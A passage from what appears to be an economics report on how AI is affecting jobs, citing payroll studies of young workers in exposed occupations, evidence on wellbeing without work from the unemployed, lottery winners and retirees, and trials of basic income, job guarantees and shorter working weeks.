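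Britain's own earlier history is a better test because the country and the industry are the same. Coal employment fell from about 700,000 in 1957 to under 300,000 in 1971, a larger loss of jobs than in the 1980s. It caused hardship in some villages, but far less than the later collapse. National unemployment was around 2 per cent, and the coal board could move men to other pits. The German mines also lost more than half their workers in the decade after 1957, during a boom. Both episodes suggest that a fast decline does limited harm when other employers are short of staff. The harm seems to depend on how fast jobs disappear relative to how fast people can find other work. This fits what the economic models assume, although the 1960s closures were spread over more years than the 1980s ones.

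### What AI has done to jobs so far

The best American data come from ADP, a company that runs payrolls. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses them to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at the same set of firms, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or speed up. By this measure, software developers and customer service staff are much more exposed than cleaners and builders.

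The sample shows no sign of widespread job loss. Total employment rose by 6 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by 4 per cent in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups while it grew by 10 per cent in the other three. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, they would have had 110 young workers for every 100 in 2022. They had 89, a shortfall of 19 per cent, compared with 15 per cent a year earlier. There is no comparable gap among older workers.

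Nearly all of this came from firms hiring fewer young people. Separations also fell, and among young workers they fell at least as much in exposed jobs as in others. Using Anthropic's records of what people ask Claude to do, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell in occupations where users mostly hand over whole tasks, but not in the same way where users mostly work alongside the AI. Base pay hardly changed.

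They call these patterns descriptive and tested several other explanations. For workers aged 22 to 25, the table gives the gap in employment growth between the most and least exposed groups, after adjusting for other differences between occupations.

| Adjusted for | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Scope for remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 |
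| All three | 8.0 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap, and the last figure is too imprecise to rule out zero. How much this weakens the case depends on why graduates are doing badly. If the pandemic damaged their schooling, the adjustment rightly removes an effect unrelated to AI, but if the cause is that AI is good at what universities teach, it removes part of AI's own effect. The cause may also be any mix of the two.

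The timing is also a problem, because exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and started to fall back in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Of the 30 points they have lost since that peak, about 13 only reversed the boom. The other 17 came after the gap had returned to its 2018 and 2019 level, so a return to normal would not explain them.

The payroll sample may also exaggerate the gap, which was 13.2 points in the payroll data over the two years to 2024 but only 2.2 in the government's American Community Survey. The two sources give similar figures for professional, information and financial firms and differ mainly on schools, hospitals and public offices. ADP's clients are larger than average, so young people who found jobs at small new firms would not show up in the payroll data. However, SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, reports that other researchers have found similar falls in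 the hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain.

France has stronger job protection than America, which makes it a useful comparison. *Generative AI* (Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, Banque de France, October 2026) finds that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since the end of 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the shortfall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28 per cent fall in junior hiring in office occupations. As in America, fewer people also left their jobs. Firms that use AI intensively did not employ significantly fewer people than others, so young people bore nearly all of whatever adjustment took place.

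Canada is the main counterexample. Statistics Canada's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI, though growth was weaker among younger and less educated employees. A newer study by the agency, reported in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, found little evidence that AI caused the drop in youth hiring, and hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI. Other causes are plausible. Statistics Canada (2026) reported that youth unemployment reached 14.6 per cent in September 2025, the highest since 2010 outside the pandemic, as uncertainty made firms reluctant to hire. CSLS (2026), an Ottawa research centre, found that vacancies had fallen fastest in entry-level work such as serving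 customers and stacking shelves, which language models cannot do.

AI probably explains some of the fall in junior hiring in America and France. It perhaps explains about half of the American gap, though that is a guess from the table, not a researcher's estimate. Its share looks smaller in Canada. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury, concludes that researchers cannot yet determine the total effect, because firms still make modest use of AI and the data cover only a short period.

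### Why a small effect can come before a large one

Even a large fall in employment among young workers would barely have shown in the national totals. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the ADP sample, and 57 per cent of them were in the two most exposed groups, so the young workers in those groups are fewer than 6 per cent of the sample. An 11 per cent fall in their employment lowers the total by about 0.6 per cent, which four years of ordinary growth easily hides.

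Adoption also tends to start slowly even when it ends fast. Suppose firms have gone only 1 per cent of the way along the S-shaped curve in Levy Yeyati's model, where machines eventually take 35 per cent of the work. On the faster path, 0.35 per cent of workers would lose their jobs that year, against 0.1 per cent on the slower one. American employers lay off about 1 per cent of workers every month in normal times, so nobody could tell the two paths apart from unemployment figures. But on the faster path, yearly losses would pass his limit on how many people the economy can place in new jobs each year in only a little over two years.

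Employers can also absorb a good deal of automation without dismissing anyone. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 claims clerks and 120 leave by choice each year. If AI lets it cut 80 clerk jobs a year, it hires 40 people instead of 120 and lays off nobody. If AI lets it cut 300, it hires nobody and dismisses 180. Nobody is dismissed until the yearly cut passes 120, and each further job cut means a dismissal. The payroll data from America and France fit the first case.

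A slow shift and a fast one would both look like this at first. For now, the losses fall on people young enough to change direction, who have usually recovered better than older workers. Philip Oreopoulos, Till von Wachter and Andrew Heisz (2012) found that Canadians who graduated in a typical recession earned about 9 per cent less at first, and that the loss halved within five years and disappeared within ten. Their recovery depended on moving up to better jobs that still existed. If AI takes over those jobs too, today's graduates will have lost both the entry-level jobs and the ones they would have moved up to.

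The data also reflect older systems than firms can now buy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in February's *International AI Safety Report* that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By December the strongest were often finishing tasks that take a day or more. Firms need time to reorganise around new tools, so employment in June 2026 mostly reflects what AI could do in 2025. Genre and Parpais (2026) analysed a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms from early 2026. They found that two-thirds of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, but only 31 per cent of those firms had yet seen productivity gains. They also report that firms expect a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

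### What an early sign would look like

The clearest warning would be a rise in layoffs in jobs exposed to AI but not in other jobs, because it would mean that firms could no longer shrink just by not hiring. American payroll data show no such rise so far, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California, which deserves watching. Company announcements are a poor guide, since firms have reasons to blame technology for cuts they would have made anyway. The first redundancies attributable to AI have been mainly in finance and IT, but DG Trésor warns that some firms use AI as an excuse.

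Another sign would be the hiring gap spreading to older workers. In one version of the American sample, workers aged 26 to 30 in the most exposed jobs were already 7 points behind. In another version, the gap was 5 points and could be due to chance. If people in their thirties and forties fell behind too, AI would be replacing experience as well as textbook knowledge, and more of the people losing out would have mortgages and long careers in one occupation.

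Economists should also look at single industries, where employment and output may first diverge. INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, reports that employment in computer programming has been falling for about two years in both France and the United States while the value the industry adds keeps rising. This looks like automation, since a slump would lower both, but the industry hired too many people during the pandemic and some of the fall may be a correction. The same pattern in accounting, insurance and law within a year or two of each other would be much stronger evidence of a fast shift.

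The most important questions for policy, and the least studied, are how long people who leave exposed jobs take to find another and how much less the new job pays. The answers would directly measure the adjustment capacity that modellers now have to guess. If people began taking longer to find work, the number of vacancies elsewhere would help show whether their unemployment was frictional, which retraining can cure, or structural, which it cannot.

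Governments would need such figures quickly. The national survey data that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used in August 2026 ended in 2024, a delay about as long as the warning time on the faster path. Payroll and tax records arrive monthly or quarterly, so a government that linked these records in advance could follow displaced workers almost in real time.

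## How people fare when they do not work

Payroll records can show whether displaced workers find new jobs, but not how people live if they never find one. Nobody has yet lived in a fully automated country, so the closest evidence comes from people who already live without a job or could afford to: the unemployed, lottery winners, pensioners, spouses who live on a partner's income, and citizens of Gulf states, most of whom long had undemanding government jobs. Chan and colleagues reviewed the health effects of plant closures and also compared these groups with one another.

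The groups differ partly because there are several ways to fare well, and a person can do well on one and badly on another. Mood is how someone feels from hour to hour. Life satisfaction is how they rate their life as a whole, often on a scale from 0 to 10. A sense of purpose is the feeling that what they do matters and that they are still developing. Mental health means freedom from conditions such as depression, and cognitive health is how well they remember and reason.

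### Ordinary days, unhappy verdicts

In *Dissatisfied with Life but Having a Good Day*, Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues (2010) asked employed and unemployed people to recall a day activity by activity and report how they had felt during each. The unemployed were less satisfied with their lives and felt sadder than employed people during similar activities. Yet the two groups felt about equally good over the whole day, because the unemployed were doing more enjoyable things while the employed were at work.

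Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employed woman works nine of her sixteen waking hours and rates them 5 out of 10. She rates the other seven hours 8, so her day averages 6.3. An unemployed neighbour who rates all sixteen hours 6.3 has an equally good day, although she enjoys her evening less than the employed woman does.

British data from 2014 and 2015 support the main result. In *Time Use, Unemployment, and Well-Being*, Hoang and Knabe (2021) found that work was among the least enjoyable parts of an employed person's day. They found no clear difference in mood between employed and unemployed people during the same activities, but an earlier version of the paper had reported that the unemployed enjoyed most activities less, so this comparison is uncertain. In both versions, unemployed people spend more of their time pleasantly. Writing for SPSP, a society of social psychologists,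 Hoang and Knabe suggest that most unemployed people can enjoy their days but suffer when they reflect on their lives.

Unemployment may have little effect on mood, but the studies of mass layoffs showed that it damages mental health. The damage may outlast the unemployment. Chan and colleagues describe a recent American study that used improved methods and found no lasting loss of wellbeing once people were back at work. A later German study used the same methods and found a loss that lasted at least five years.

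### Jahoda's five benefits and Fryer's reply

Researchers disagree about why unemployment hurts. The oldest evidence comes from Marienthal, an Austrian village whose flax mill closed at the start of the Great Depression. By 1932 three-quarters of its families had nobody in work. The psychologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied how the villagers used their free time. Susskind (2023) recounts in *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI* that villagers borrowed fewer library books, left political parties and stopped going to cultural events, and that the men even walked more slowly.

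Jahoda later argued that a job has one intended benefit, pay, and five hidden ones. It divides up the day, brings people into contact with others, gives them a status and an identity, keeps them active, and involves them in a purpose larger than their own. She thought unemployed people suffer mainly from losing these five, but the psychologist David Fryer replied in 1986 that they suffer mainly from losing the pay. In his view, people who don't know how they will cover next month's rent can't plan, and so lose control of their lives. Villagers in Marienthal had lost both the mill and their wages, so evidence from the village can't show which loss did more harm.

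In a rich country without jobs, a secure income for everybody would prevent most of the harm if Fryer is right, but a good deal of it would remain if Jahoda is right.

The most direct comparison that Chan and colleagues cite is an Australian study by Creed and Macintyre, which measured both financial strain and the loss of work's other benefits among unemployed people. Money worries were the strongest predictor of poor wellbeing. Lack of status, daily structure and shared purpose also predicted it, but lack of social contact and activity did not. The study measured people only once, so it can't rule out that unhappy people worry more about money. It also included only unemployed people, many of whom were presumably poor. If nobody were poor, lack of status and purpose could account for most of any remaining harm.

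Other evidence is also split between Fryer and Jahoda. In Fryer's favour, a study of plant closures found that depression increased almost four times as much among American workers who lost their jobs as among European ones. Savings protected the Americans but made no difference in Europe, where benefits were better. More generous unemployment benefits within the United States have also reduced suicide. In Jahoda's favour, lost income does not explain all of the harm. She seems to have been wrong about social contact, since European surveys find that the unemployed see friends and family at least as often as other people do. But they drop out of clubs and outings that cost money, and many of the people they see are also out of work.

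Neither theory explains pensioners easily. They lose all five hidden benefits and usually some income, and most of them are fine.

### Lottery winners and the wish to work

In several surveys of American and Swedish lottery winners, 85 to 89 per cent had kept working. Such figures, which defenders of work often cite to show that people want more than pay from a job, are weaker evidence for that than they seem.

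The best-known American survey of lottery winners is Arvey, Harpaz and Liao's *Work Centrality and Post-Award Work Behavior of Lottery Winners*. The researchers wrote to everyone who had won large prizes in Ohio over a decade, and to some winners in Iowa. Only 16 per cent of those who got the letter replied. Of the 117 whose answers could be used, 100 were still working. The average prize was $3.63 million among all 117 and $2.59 million among those still working, which implies an average of nearly $10 million among the 17 who quit. People who said that work was important in their lives were less likely to quit, especially after a very large win. But the researchers asked about this only after the win, so some of those who quit may have changed their minds about work.

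Arvey and colleagues found that the lottery winners who replied to the survey had won about as much as those who did not, but they could not check whether winners who had quit work were less likely to reply. Another 174 letters came back because the address was out of date, and winners who had stopped working could more easily have moved. Arvey and colleagues also cite earlier studies by the sociologist H. Roy Kaplan, whose results varied widely. In one, nearly 80 per cent of people who won a million dollars quit. In a later one, only 11 per cent of winners did.

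Tax records avoid the bias that arises when only some people answer a survey. In *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth*, Golosov, Graber and colleagues (2023) followed 90,731 working-age Americans who won at least $30,000 in lotteries between 1999 and 2016, and compared them with people who won in later years, who should be similar apart from when they won. Winners' earnings fell by 10 to 12 per cent. For every extra $100,000 won, the share with a job fell by 3.7 percentage points. The fall was 5.2 points among the poorest quarter and 2.3 among the richest, perhaps because $100,000 replaces more years of a low wage, or because low-paid jobs are less pleasant.

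The median prize in these records was worth only $44,000 after tax, too little to retire on. Even so, for each extra dollar a year that winners had to spend, households earned about 50 cents less. *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues, 2017) estimates a much smaller drop among Swedes, of 4 to 17 cents depending on age, using a model fitted to randomly assigned prizes. How much people would work if they did not have to may therefore differ a good deal between countries.

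European lottery winners work a little less on average but rarely quit. *Gambling Windfall Decisions* (Furaker and Hedenus, 2009) reports that in a Swedish survey of winners, fewer than 12 per cent had quit, 24 per cent had taken unpaid full-time leave, 16 per cent had cut their hours and 62 per cent had done none of these. Dutch winners also worked shorter hours but seldom left the labour force (*Labor Supply Effects of Winning a Lottery*, 2015). Many people seem to want work on easier terms, which is close to what Spencer proposes.

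Money also makes people more satisfied without making them noticeably happier. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, surveyed 3,362 Swedish lottery players 5 to 22 years after their draws and compared those whose prizes differed only by chance. Each $100,000 won raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, a small gain that did not fade over the years. The effects on happiness and mental health were smaller and could have been zero. So a cash payment may improve how people judge their lives, as losing a job worsens it, while their mood changes much less.

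Lottery winners are good evidence of how people fare when work is optional, because they could still work if they wanted to. They are much weaker evidence about full automation, under which a winner who loved being a surgeon would no longer be needed as one.

### Stopping by choice

Retirement is the most common way to live without a job, and most people adjust to it well. More than 90 per cent of American retirees are satisfied with their lives. In one study that followed people as they retired, wellbeing stayed much the same for about 70 per cent, fell and then recovered for 25 per cent, and improved for 5 per cent, often after they left stressful jobs. The study found no group whose wellbeing fell permanently, but it included only people who lived at least eight years into retirement, which leaves out many of the sickest.

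Between 20 and 30 per cent of retirees say they had no real choice about retiring, because of illness, redundancy or someone who needed their care. They do much worse than people who chose to retire, and on average their wellbeing declines much as it does for unemployed people. The gap remains when researchers compare people with similar health and income, so it does not seem to come from illness alone. Choice matters for mothers too. In one study, mothers who were at home but wanted a job fared worst, behind even those who worked because they needed the money and would have preferred to be at home.

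Chan and colleagues therefore treat choice as a main part of their explanation. Choice could matter because people dislike being forced, or because those who choose get a life that suits them. The difference matters after full automation, when nobody would have a choice about holding an economically useful job. If the harm comes from being forced, everyone would be in the position of a forced retiree. If it comes from people having lives that don't suit them, those who would have chosen leisure anyway would lose nothing. The retirement studies do not separate these two explanations.

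Retirement slightly reduces people's sense of purpose on average, but often increases it for those who leave badly paid or physically hard jobs in which they had little control. Its effect on the mind is more worrying. The economists Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis compared countries with different pension rules, since a person's memory cannot affect the age at which her country lets her retire, and found that early retirement led to a significant drop in cognitive ability. Differences in schooling and health between countries could have influenced this result, but later studies within the United States and Britain found the same effect, which seems to be larger for men. No one has shown that a 25-year-old who never took a job would decline in the same way, and she might not if she spent decades studying, playing music or raising children.

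Some activities replace part of what a job provides. Older people who volunteer have better health, memory and life satisfaction than those who don't. The benefits appear at about an hour a week and grow little beyond two hours. Healthier people are more likely to volunteer, so these differences probably overstate the effect of volunteering. People who have hobbies or exercise also tend to be less depressed. Looking after grandchildren now and then seems to help, but bringing them up full-time is a strain. The benefits of volunteering are larger for people who feel appreciated. If that appreciation depends on meeting a real need, full automation would take away some of the benefit.

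### From unemployed to retired

In Germany, people who are unemployed until they reach pension age become substantially more satisfied with their lives when they retire, according to *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014). Their income and daily routine stay about the same, and almost the only change is that they now count as retired rather than unemployed. People who retire from a job stay about as satisfied as before. The rise for the unemployed is around 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, about twice what newlyweds gain, according to Marginal Revolution's *What happens when the unemployed retire?* (2014).

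Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb use social norms to explain why unemployed people become more satisfied with life when they retire. Society expects healthy people of working age to have a job but does not expect it of pensioners, so unemployed people who retire no longer fall short of the norm. In a summary for VoxEU, a site where economists describe their research, they report that retirement returns life satisfaction to its level before the last spell of unemployment. They conclude that lost identity accounts for most of the long-term psychological harm of unemployment. Two findings in their poster fit this explanation. The gain is larger for men, on whom the expectation to work probably weighs more. It is also larger when an outside event leads to retirement, which makes it less likely that the gain arises because people retire when they are already starting to feel better.

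A European study found that depression fell by 23 per cent when people passed their country's early retirement age. Neither their state payments nor their social activities increased.

Norms are a good explanation but probably not the only one. A pension lasts for life, whereas unemployment benefit can stop and often depends on applying for jobs. A new pensioner may have the same income as last month but be much surer of next year's, and she no longer has to apply for jobs and face rejection. Relief of this kind would support Fryer, who blamed insecurity and loss of control, as much as it supports a theory of stigma. Both explanations imply that paying people without making them look for work should do them more good than giving them the same money with conditions.

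Comparisons between places suggest that social norms affect how much unemployment hurts people. An analysis of 29 studies found that unemployment does more harm in countries where people feel more strongly that everyone ought to work. It generally hurts men more than women. In Germany, living with a partner makes it worse for men and less bad for women. In Britain, losing a job hurts less if a partner, other adults in the household or many people of the same sex in the region are also out of work, even though new jobs are harder to find where many people are unemployed. People who still have jobs can become less happy when those around them are out of work, perhaps because they fear losing their own jobs.

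### Living on income that someone else controls

Gulf citizens used to be almost guaranteed a job. In 2001 most Gulf states employed more than 60 per cent of their working citizens in the public sector, and the United Arab Emirates employed about 90 per cent. Many young citizens preferred to stay unemployed and wait for a public job. Public employees in Arab countries report more happiness and life satisfaction than private ones. But they have also had higher pay, more security and lighter workloads, and they were not randomly assigned to their jobs, so the comparison cannot show that a state job with ordinary pay would have the same effect. It does show that people can be content in jobs that are not demanding or very useful to an employer.

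After oil prices crashed in 2014, governments tried to move citizens into private firms, but many would not accept the wages. When governments also cut subsidies on basic goods, people protested, and the authorities often responded with repression. Leicht and Drago fear something similar once governments no longer need people's labour. The events after 2014 show that dependence can go badly even where people had been content for decades, a risk that happiness surveys from the good years could not have revealed.

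People who depend on a spouse's income face the same risk on a smaller scale. Wives with their own earnings are more likely to leave an unhappy marriage, but no more likely to leave a happy one. Husbands who depend entirely on their wives' income show more distress than those who earn about as much as their wives. When couples divorce after 50, the woman's standard of living falls by 45 per cent on average and the man's by 21 per cent, partly because many women gave up years of earning to raise children.

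Depending on a provider may do little harm while the provider is generous, and the main harm comes if the support ends. A wife who relied on her husband's income can at least look for a job then, but a citizen could not after full automation, which strengthens the case for people owning shares in their own names.

### Which way the comparisons mislead

Nearly all these people live where most other adults work, which Chan and colleagues name as the most significant limitation of their review. Susskind argues that even a well-measured link between work and meaning may not hold in a society where few people have jobs, since people may find meaning in whatever occupies most of their time. Attitudes to work have changed before. He cites a law of ancient Thebes that barred people from public office unless they had stayed out of trade for ten years. Living among workers biases the evidence in both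 directions, because some of these groups suffer from it and others benefit.

| Group | Like life after full automation | Unlike it | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed | No job to be had | Poor, insecure and surrounded by people with jobs | Too gloomy |
| Lottery winners | Income without work | Their jobs are still open, and their friends are at work all day | Exaggerates the wish to work |
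| Willing retirees | Secure income and no pressure to work | A career behind them, and people who need their help | Too rosy |
| Gulf citizens | The state shares out income that their labour did not produce | A job title, and migrants of lower status to do the hard work | Too rosy |
| Dependent spouses | Someone else controls the income | They often do housework and care that the family needs | Unclear |

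The stigma of unemployment would probably fade if hardly anyone had a job, so the distress of today's unemployed overstates how much people would suffer in a fully automated country with generous incomes. The contentment of retirees could understate it just as much, because they can look back on decades of being useful and can still help at a charity shop or collect grandchildren from school. Full automation would remove both the stigma and the usefulness, and no group in these studies has lost both while remaining financially comfortable. Marienthal comes closest to a place where nearly everyone was idle, but its people were poor.

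The evidence from the unemployed applies much more directly during the transition than after it, because displaced workers would live among people who still had jobs. A fast shift has an advantage here, since more of the people around them would also be out of work. But the advantage is small, given that the Danish study of plant closures found that job loss raised deaths more where local unemployment was high.

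Without waiting for mass unemployment, a government could also weaken the stigma by letting displaced workers in their fifties retire at once, as Germany did with its underground miners. Retirement would probably help younger people less, because many people regard it as a reward for a working life. The closest cases of younger retirees are people who save hard to stop work in their thirties or forties, and Chan and colleagues left them for future research.

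## Trials of basic income, guaranteed jobs and shorter hours

Lottery winners and pensioners live on income other than wages, but neither group is much like a 30-year-old whose occupation has disappeared. The most direct way to learn how working-age people would use a secure income is to give one to a randomly chosen group and compare them with the rest. Researchers have done this with cash in several countries, and others have tested guaranteed jobs or a shorter week on the same pay.

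### A thousand dollars a month

Supporters of a basic income hope that people who no longer depend on a wage will hold out for better jobs, study, look after relatives or start businesses. Critics expect them simply to work less.

In one of the largest American trials, two charities randomly assigned 3,000 people on low incomes, aged 21 to 40, in Texas and Illinois to two groups. For three years from November 2020, 1,000 of them got $1,000 a month and a control group of 2,000 got $50 a month. The larger payment raised the average household's income by about 40 per cent. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that its recipients worked 1.3 hours a week less than the control group and were 4.1 percentage points less likely to have a job. Their partners cut their hours by about as much. For each dollar the charities paid, the household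 earned about 28 cents less.

Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues ruled out even small increases in time spent on childcare, exercise, job hunting and self-improvement. They also asked detailed questions about pay, training, stability and treatment at work, and found no improvement in any of them. Recipients were more interested in starting a business, but hardly more of them did so. The extra leisure is a drawback for a government that wants people to keep producing, but someone who wants work to be optional should count it as a benefit, since recipients chose it over the pay they could have earned.

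Recipients' wellbeing and mental health improved in the first year, but by the second they were no longer clearly better than the control group's. *New Research*, a list of the project's companion papers, reports some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important for individuals and for society.

### The German pilot

A German charity, Mein Grundeinkommen, paid 107 people €1,200 a month for three years from 2021. More than two million people had applied. The researchers limited the trial to applicants aged 21 to 40 who lived alone on modest incomes, sorted them into groups of 32 similar people and drew two from each group to receive the money. The other 1,580 people formed the control group.

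The trial became known for showing that a basic income doesn't make people stop working. Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025), in *Basic income and labor supply*, used social security records and found that the share of people with jobs fell by about four percentage points in both groups. Recipients worked 1.3 fewer hours a week relative to the control group, but there were so few recipients that this could be due to chance. They were no more likely than the control group to change employer.

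Hours fell by the same amount in the German and American trials, so the two results conflict less than their headline findings suggest. The estimated effects on employment differ, at 0.3 percentage points in Germany and 4.1 in America. But both estimates are uncertain, and a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in five even if the true effects were equal. The German figures rule out only changes in employment of more than about five points in either direction, and five points would be two million people in a country with 40 million workers.

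The results for wellbeing differ much more. *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency* (Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues, 2025) found a gain of 0.38 standard deviations in a combined measure of mental health, purpose in life and life satisfaction, enough to lift someone from the middle of the control group to above about 65 per cent of it. Eighteen months after the last payment, the gain was still 0.36. Recipients spent 1.3 more hours a week with friends, saved more than a third of the money and gave away 7 to 8 per cent of it. Only their extra satisfaction with their income faded.

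Bohmann and colleagues think the German payments did more good because each recipient controlled the whole sum. The American households had three members on average, so each member would get about $330 a month if they shared the money. The Germans also had health insurance and a stronger welfare state, so they could spend the money on changing their lives instead of on emergencies. When the trials began, 94 per cent of the Germans were working, compared with 58 per cent of the Americans, and the Germans kept working.

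These explanations are plausible, but the gain is suspiciously large. Per dollar, the €43,200 payment raised life satisfaction about twenty times as much as the Swedish lottery prizes did, though researchers surveyed the lottery players many years after they won. Bohmann and colleagues suggest that regular payments do more good than a windfall, but the American payments were regular too. The recipients were chosen from more than two million applicants, and about half the participants already favoured a basic income, so some may have wanted to report that it worked. Bohmann and colleagues consider this unlikely. They had planned to measure a stress hormone in participants' hair, but too few people sent samples. Their preregistered plan did not include the wellbeing questions they relied on.

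### Finland and Kenya

Finland tested whether people would work more if they could keep their benefit after finding a job. According to the overview *Universal Basic Income* (2019), it paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month for two years from 2017. The sum roughly matched the basic unemployment benefit after tax, so recipients who stayed unemployed were no better off, but they no longer had to look for work to get it. The government chose recipients at random and made taking part compulsory, so the sample was not skewed towards people who liked the idea.

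Jouko Verho and colleagues (2022) found no effect on employment in the first year, even though recipients gained much more financially from taking a job than before. In the second year recipients worked about six days more than the control group, but the government had meanwhile tightened the rules for ordinary benefits, so the difference can't be clearly attributed to the trial. High benefits were evidently not the main reason these people were out of work. Many had probably lost touch with employers or lacked the right skills.

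In a telephone survey at the end of the trial, recipients rated their lives at 7.3 out of 10, and the control group at 6.8. This is weak support for the idea that money does people more good when they don't have to apply for jobs to get it, because only 31 per cent of recipients and 20 per cent of the control group answered.

In rural Kenya the charity GiveDirectly is paying every adult in 44 villages about $0.75 a day for twelve years. Adults in 80 other villages got the same daily amount for two years, those in 71 villages got about $500 in one payment, and 100 villages got nothing. The economists Abhijit Banerjee, Michael Faye and colleagues (2023) found that over the first two years people did not work fewer hours in total, but many moved from working for others to running small businesses of their own. An earlier report on the same trial, from the first months of the pandemic, found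 modest reductions in hunger, sickness and depression.

| Trial | Recipients | Payment | Effect on work | Effect on wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,000 people on low incomes | $1,000 a month for 3 years | 1.3 fewer hours a week; 4.1 points fewer in work | A gain that faded after a year |
| Germany | 107 people living alone, nearly all in work | €1,200 a month for 3 years | 1.3 fewer hours a week, possibly by chance; employment unchanged | A large gain that lasted |
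| Finland | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month for 2 years, replacing benefit | None in the first year | A gain, but few people answered |
| Kenya | Every adult in 44 villages | About $0.75 a day for 12 years | Same hours, more self-employment | Modest gains |

In a poor village, a little cash lets people buy shop stock or a sewing machine, which makes their work more productive. Few people in Dallas or Berlin are held back only by a lack of such things, so extra money there mostly goes on consumption, savings and time off. Trials in rich countries are therefore the better guide to how people would behave after automation. The Kenyan trial is more useful for showing how the expectation of future payments affects behaviour. After two years, people in the twelve-year villages had started more new businesses than people in the two-year villages, although both groups had received the same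 amount and differed only in what they expected to receive later.

### Paid work against the same money

None of these trials gave people a job, so they could not separate the benefits of work from the benefits of its wages. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that could separate the two, with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh. The Rohingya fled persecution in Myanmar, and Bangladesh bars them from formal work, so many have little to do in the camps. The experiment divided the refugees at random into three groups. One group did paid survey work for about two months, another received the same weekly payments without working, and a control group received neither.

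Work raised wellbeing substantially more than cash did. In a 2021 version of the paper, Hussam and colleagues reported that cash alone did not improve wellbeing, although each weekly payment was more than twice what recipients had in savings. Most of the benefit of work went to men. When the researchers offered to let the workers carry on for a while without pay, 66 per cent accepted, which is striking given how poor they were, though some may have hoped that a paid job would follow.

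This is the best evidence for Jahoda's view that a job provides more than its wage. It also bears on whether being jobless would still do harm if nobody had a job. Few people in the camp had jobs, so unemployment can hardly have carried the stigma it does in Germany, yet people still gained from having work. But the refugees were traumatised and confined, and had few alternatives. A short survey job might add much less for someone with a secure income in a free city, who could join a choir or study law.

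The German trial showed that cash can improve the lives of people with jobs. It couldn't show whether cash can replace work, because nearly all its recipients were already employed. Among people who received money while out of work, the Finns seemed to benefit but the Rohingya did not.

### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

A job guarantee offers paid work to anyone who cannot find it elsewhere. By itself it keeps work compulsory, since people still have to take the job to get the money. Combined with a basic income, it could provide jobs for people who miss the benefits of working, while everyone else stays at home.

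Austria tried a job guarantee in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal, where Jahoda and her colleagues had studied unemployment ninety years earlier. From October 2020 to March 2024 the public employment service offered a job to every resident who had been out of work for nine months or more. Some took subsidised jobs at private firms. Most earned at least the minimum wage of about €1,500 a month at a new social enterprise, where they restored furniture, looked after public gardens, helped elderly residents or refurbished the local museum. Nobody who was offered a job after the preparatory training turned it down, though refusing carried no penalty.

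Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, paired 62 participants with similar backgrounds and drew lots within each pair to decide who would start work four months earlier. In February 2021, when only the early group had started, their incomes were €392 a month higher than those of the people still waiting. They also scored 0.68 against 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1 that covers money worries and Jahoda's five hidden benefits of work.

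That result supports Jahoda's theory less clearly than most people would assume, because the scale also draws on Fryer's. Relief from money worries improved by 0.20, while the five hidden benefits improved by 0.09 on average. Of those five, recognition from others rose most, and the rises in daily structure and shared purpose were small enough to be chance. Only 43 people answered these questions, so the breakdown is rough. The job also raised incomes by 44 per cent, and the trial can't show how much the same money would have helped without the job. Anxiety and depression did not clearly improve.

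After those four months the second group had joined the programme too, leaving no control group, so Kasy and Lehner compared participants with unemployed people in three similar towns. The gains in hidden benefits lasted at least a year, though only about a third of the people surveyed in the other towns replied. Over the whole programme, participants spent an average of 771 days in work, against 216 days in the other towns, and nearly all the extra days were in subsidised jobs. Short-term unemployment in Gramatneusiedl did not rise, which suggests that the new jobs had not pushed other people out of theirs. The programme cost €1,092 a month for each participant, including benefits, compared with €850 for each unemployed person elsewhere.

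The trial shows that a rich country can nearly end long-term unemployment in one town at moderate cost, and that the people involved welcome it. It is less informative about a time when machines could restore furniture better and more cheaply than people can.

### A shorter week

Shorter hours reduce compulsory work without requiring anyone to pay people for not working. In most recent trials of the four-day week, staff keep their full pay and promise to produce as much in 80 per cent of the time. Firms usually spend some weeks beforehand cutting meetings and other low-value tasks.

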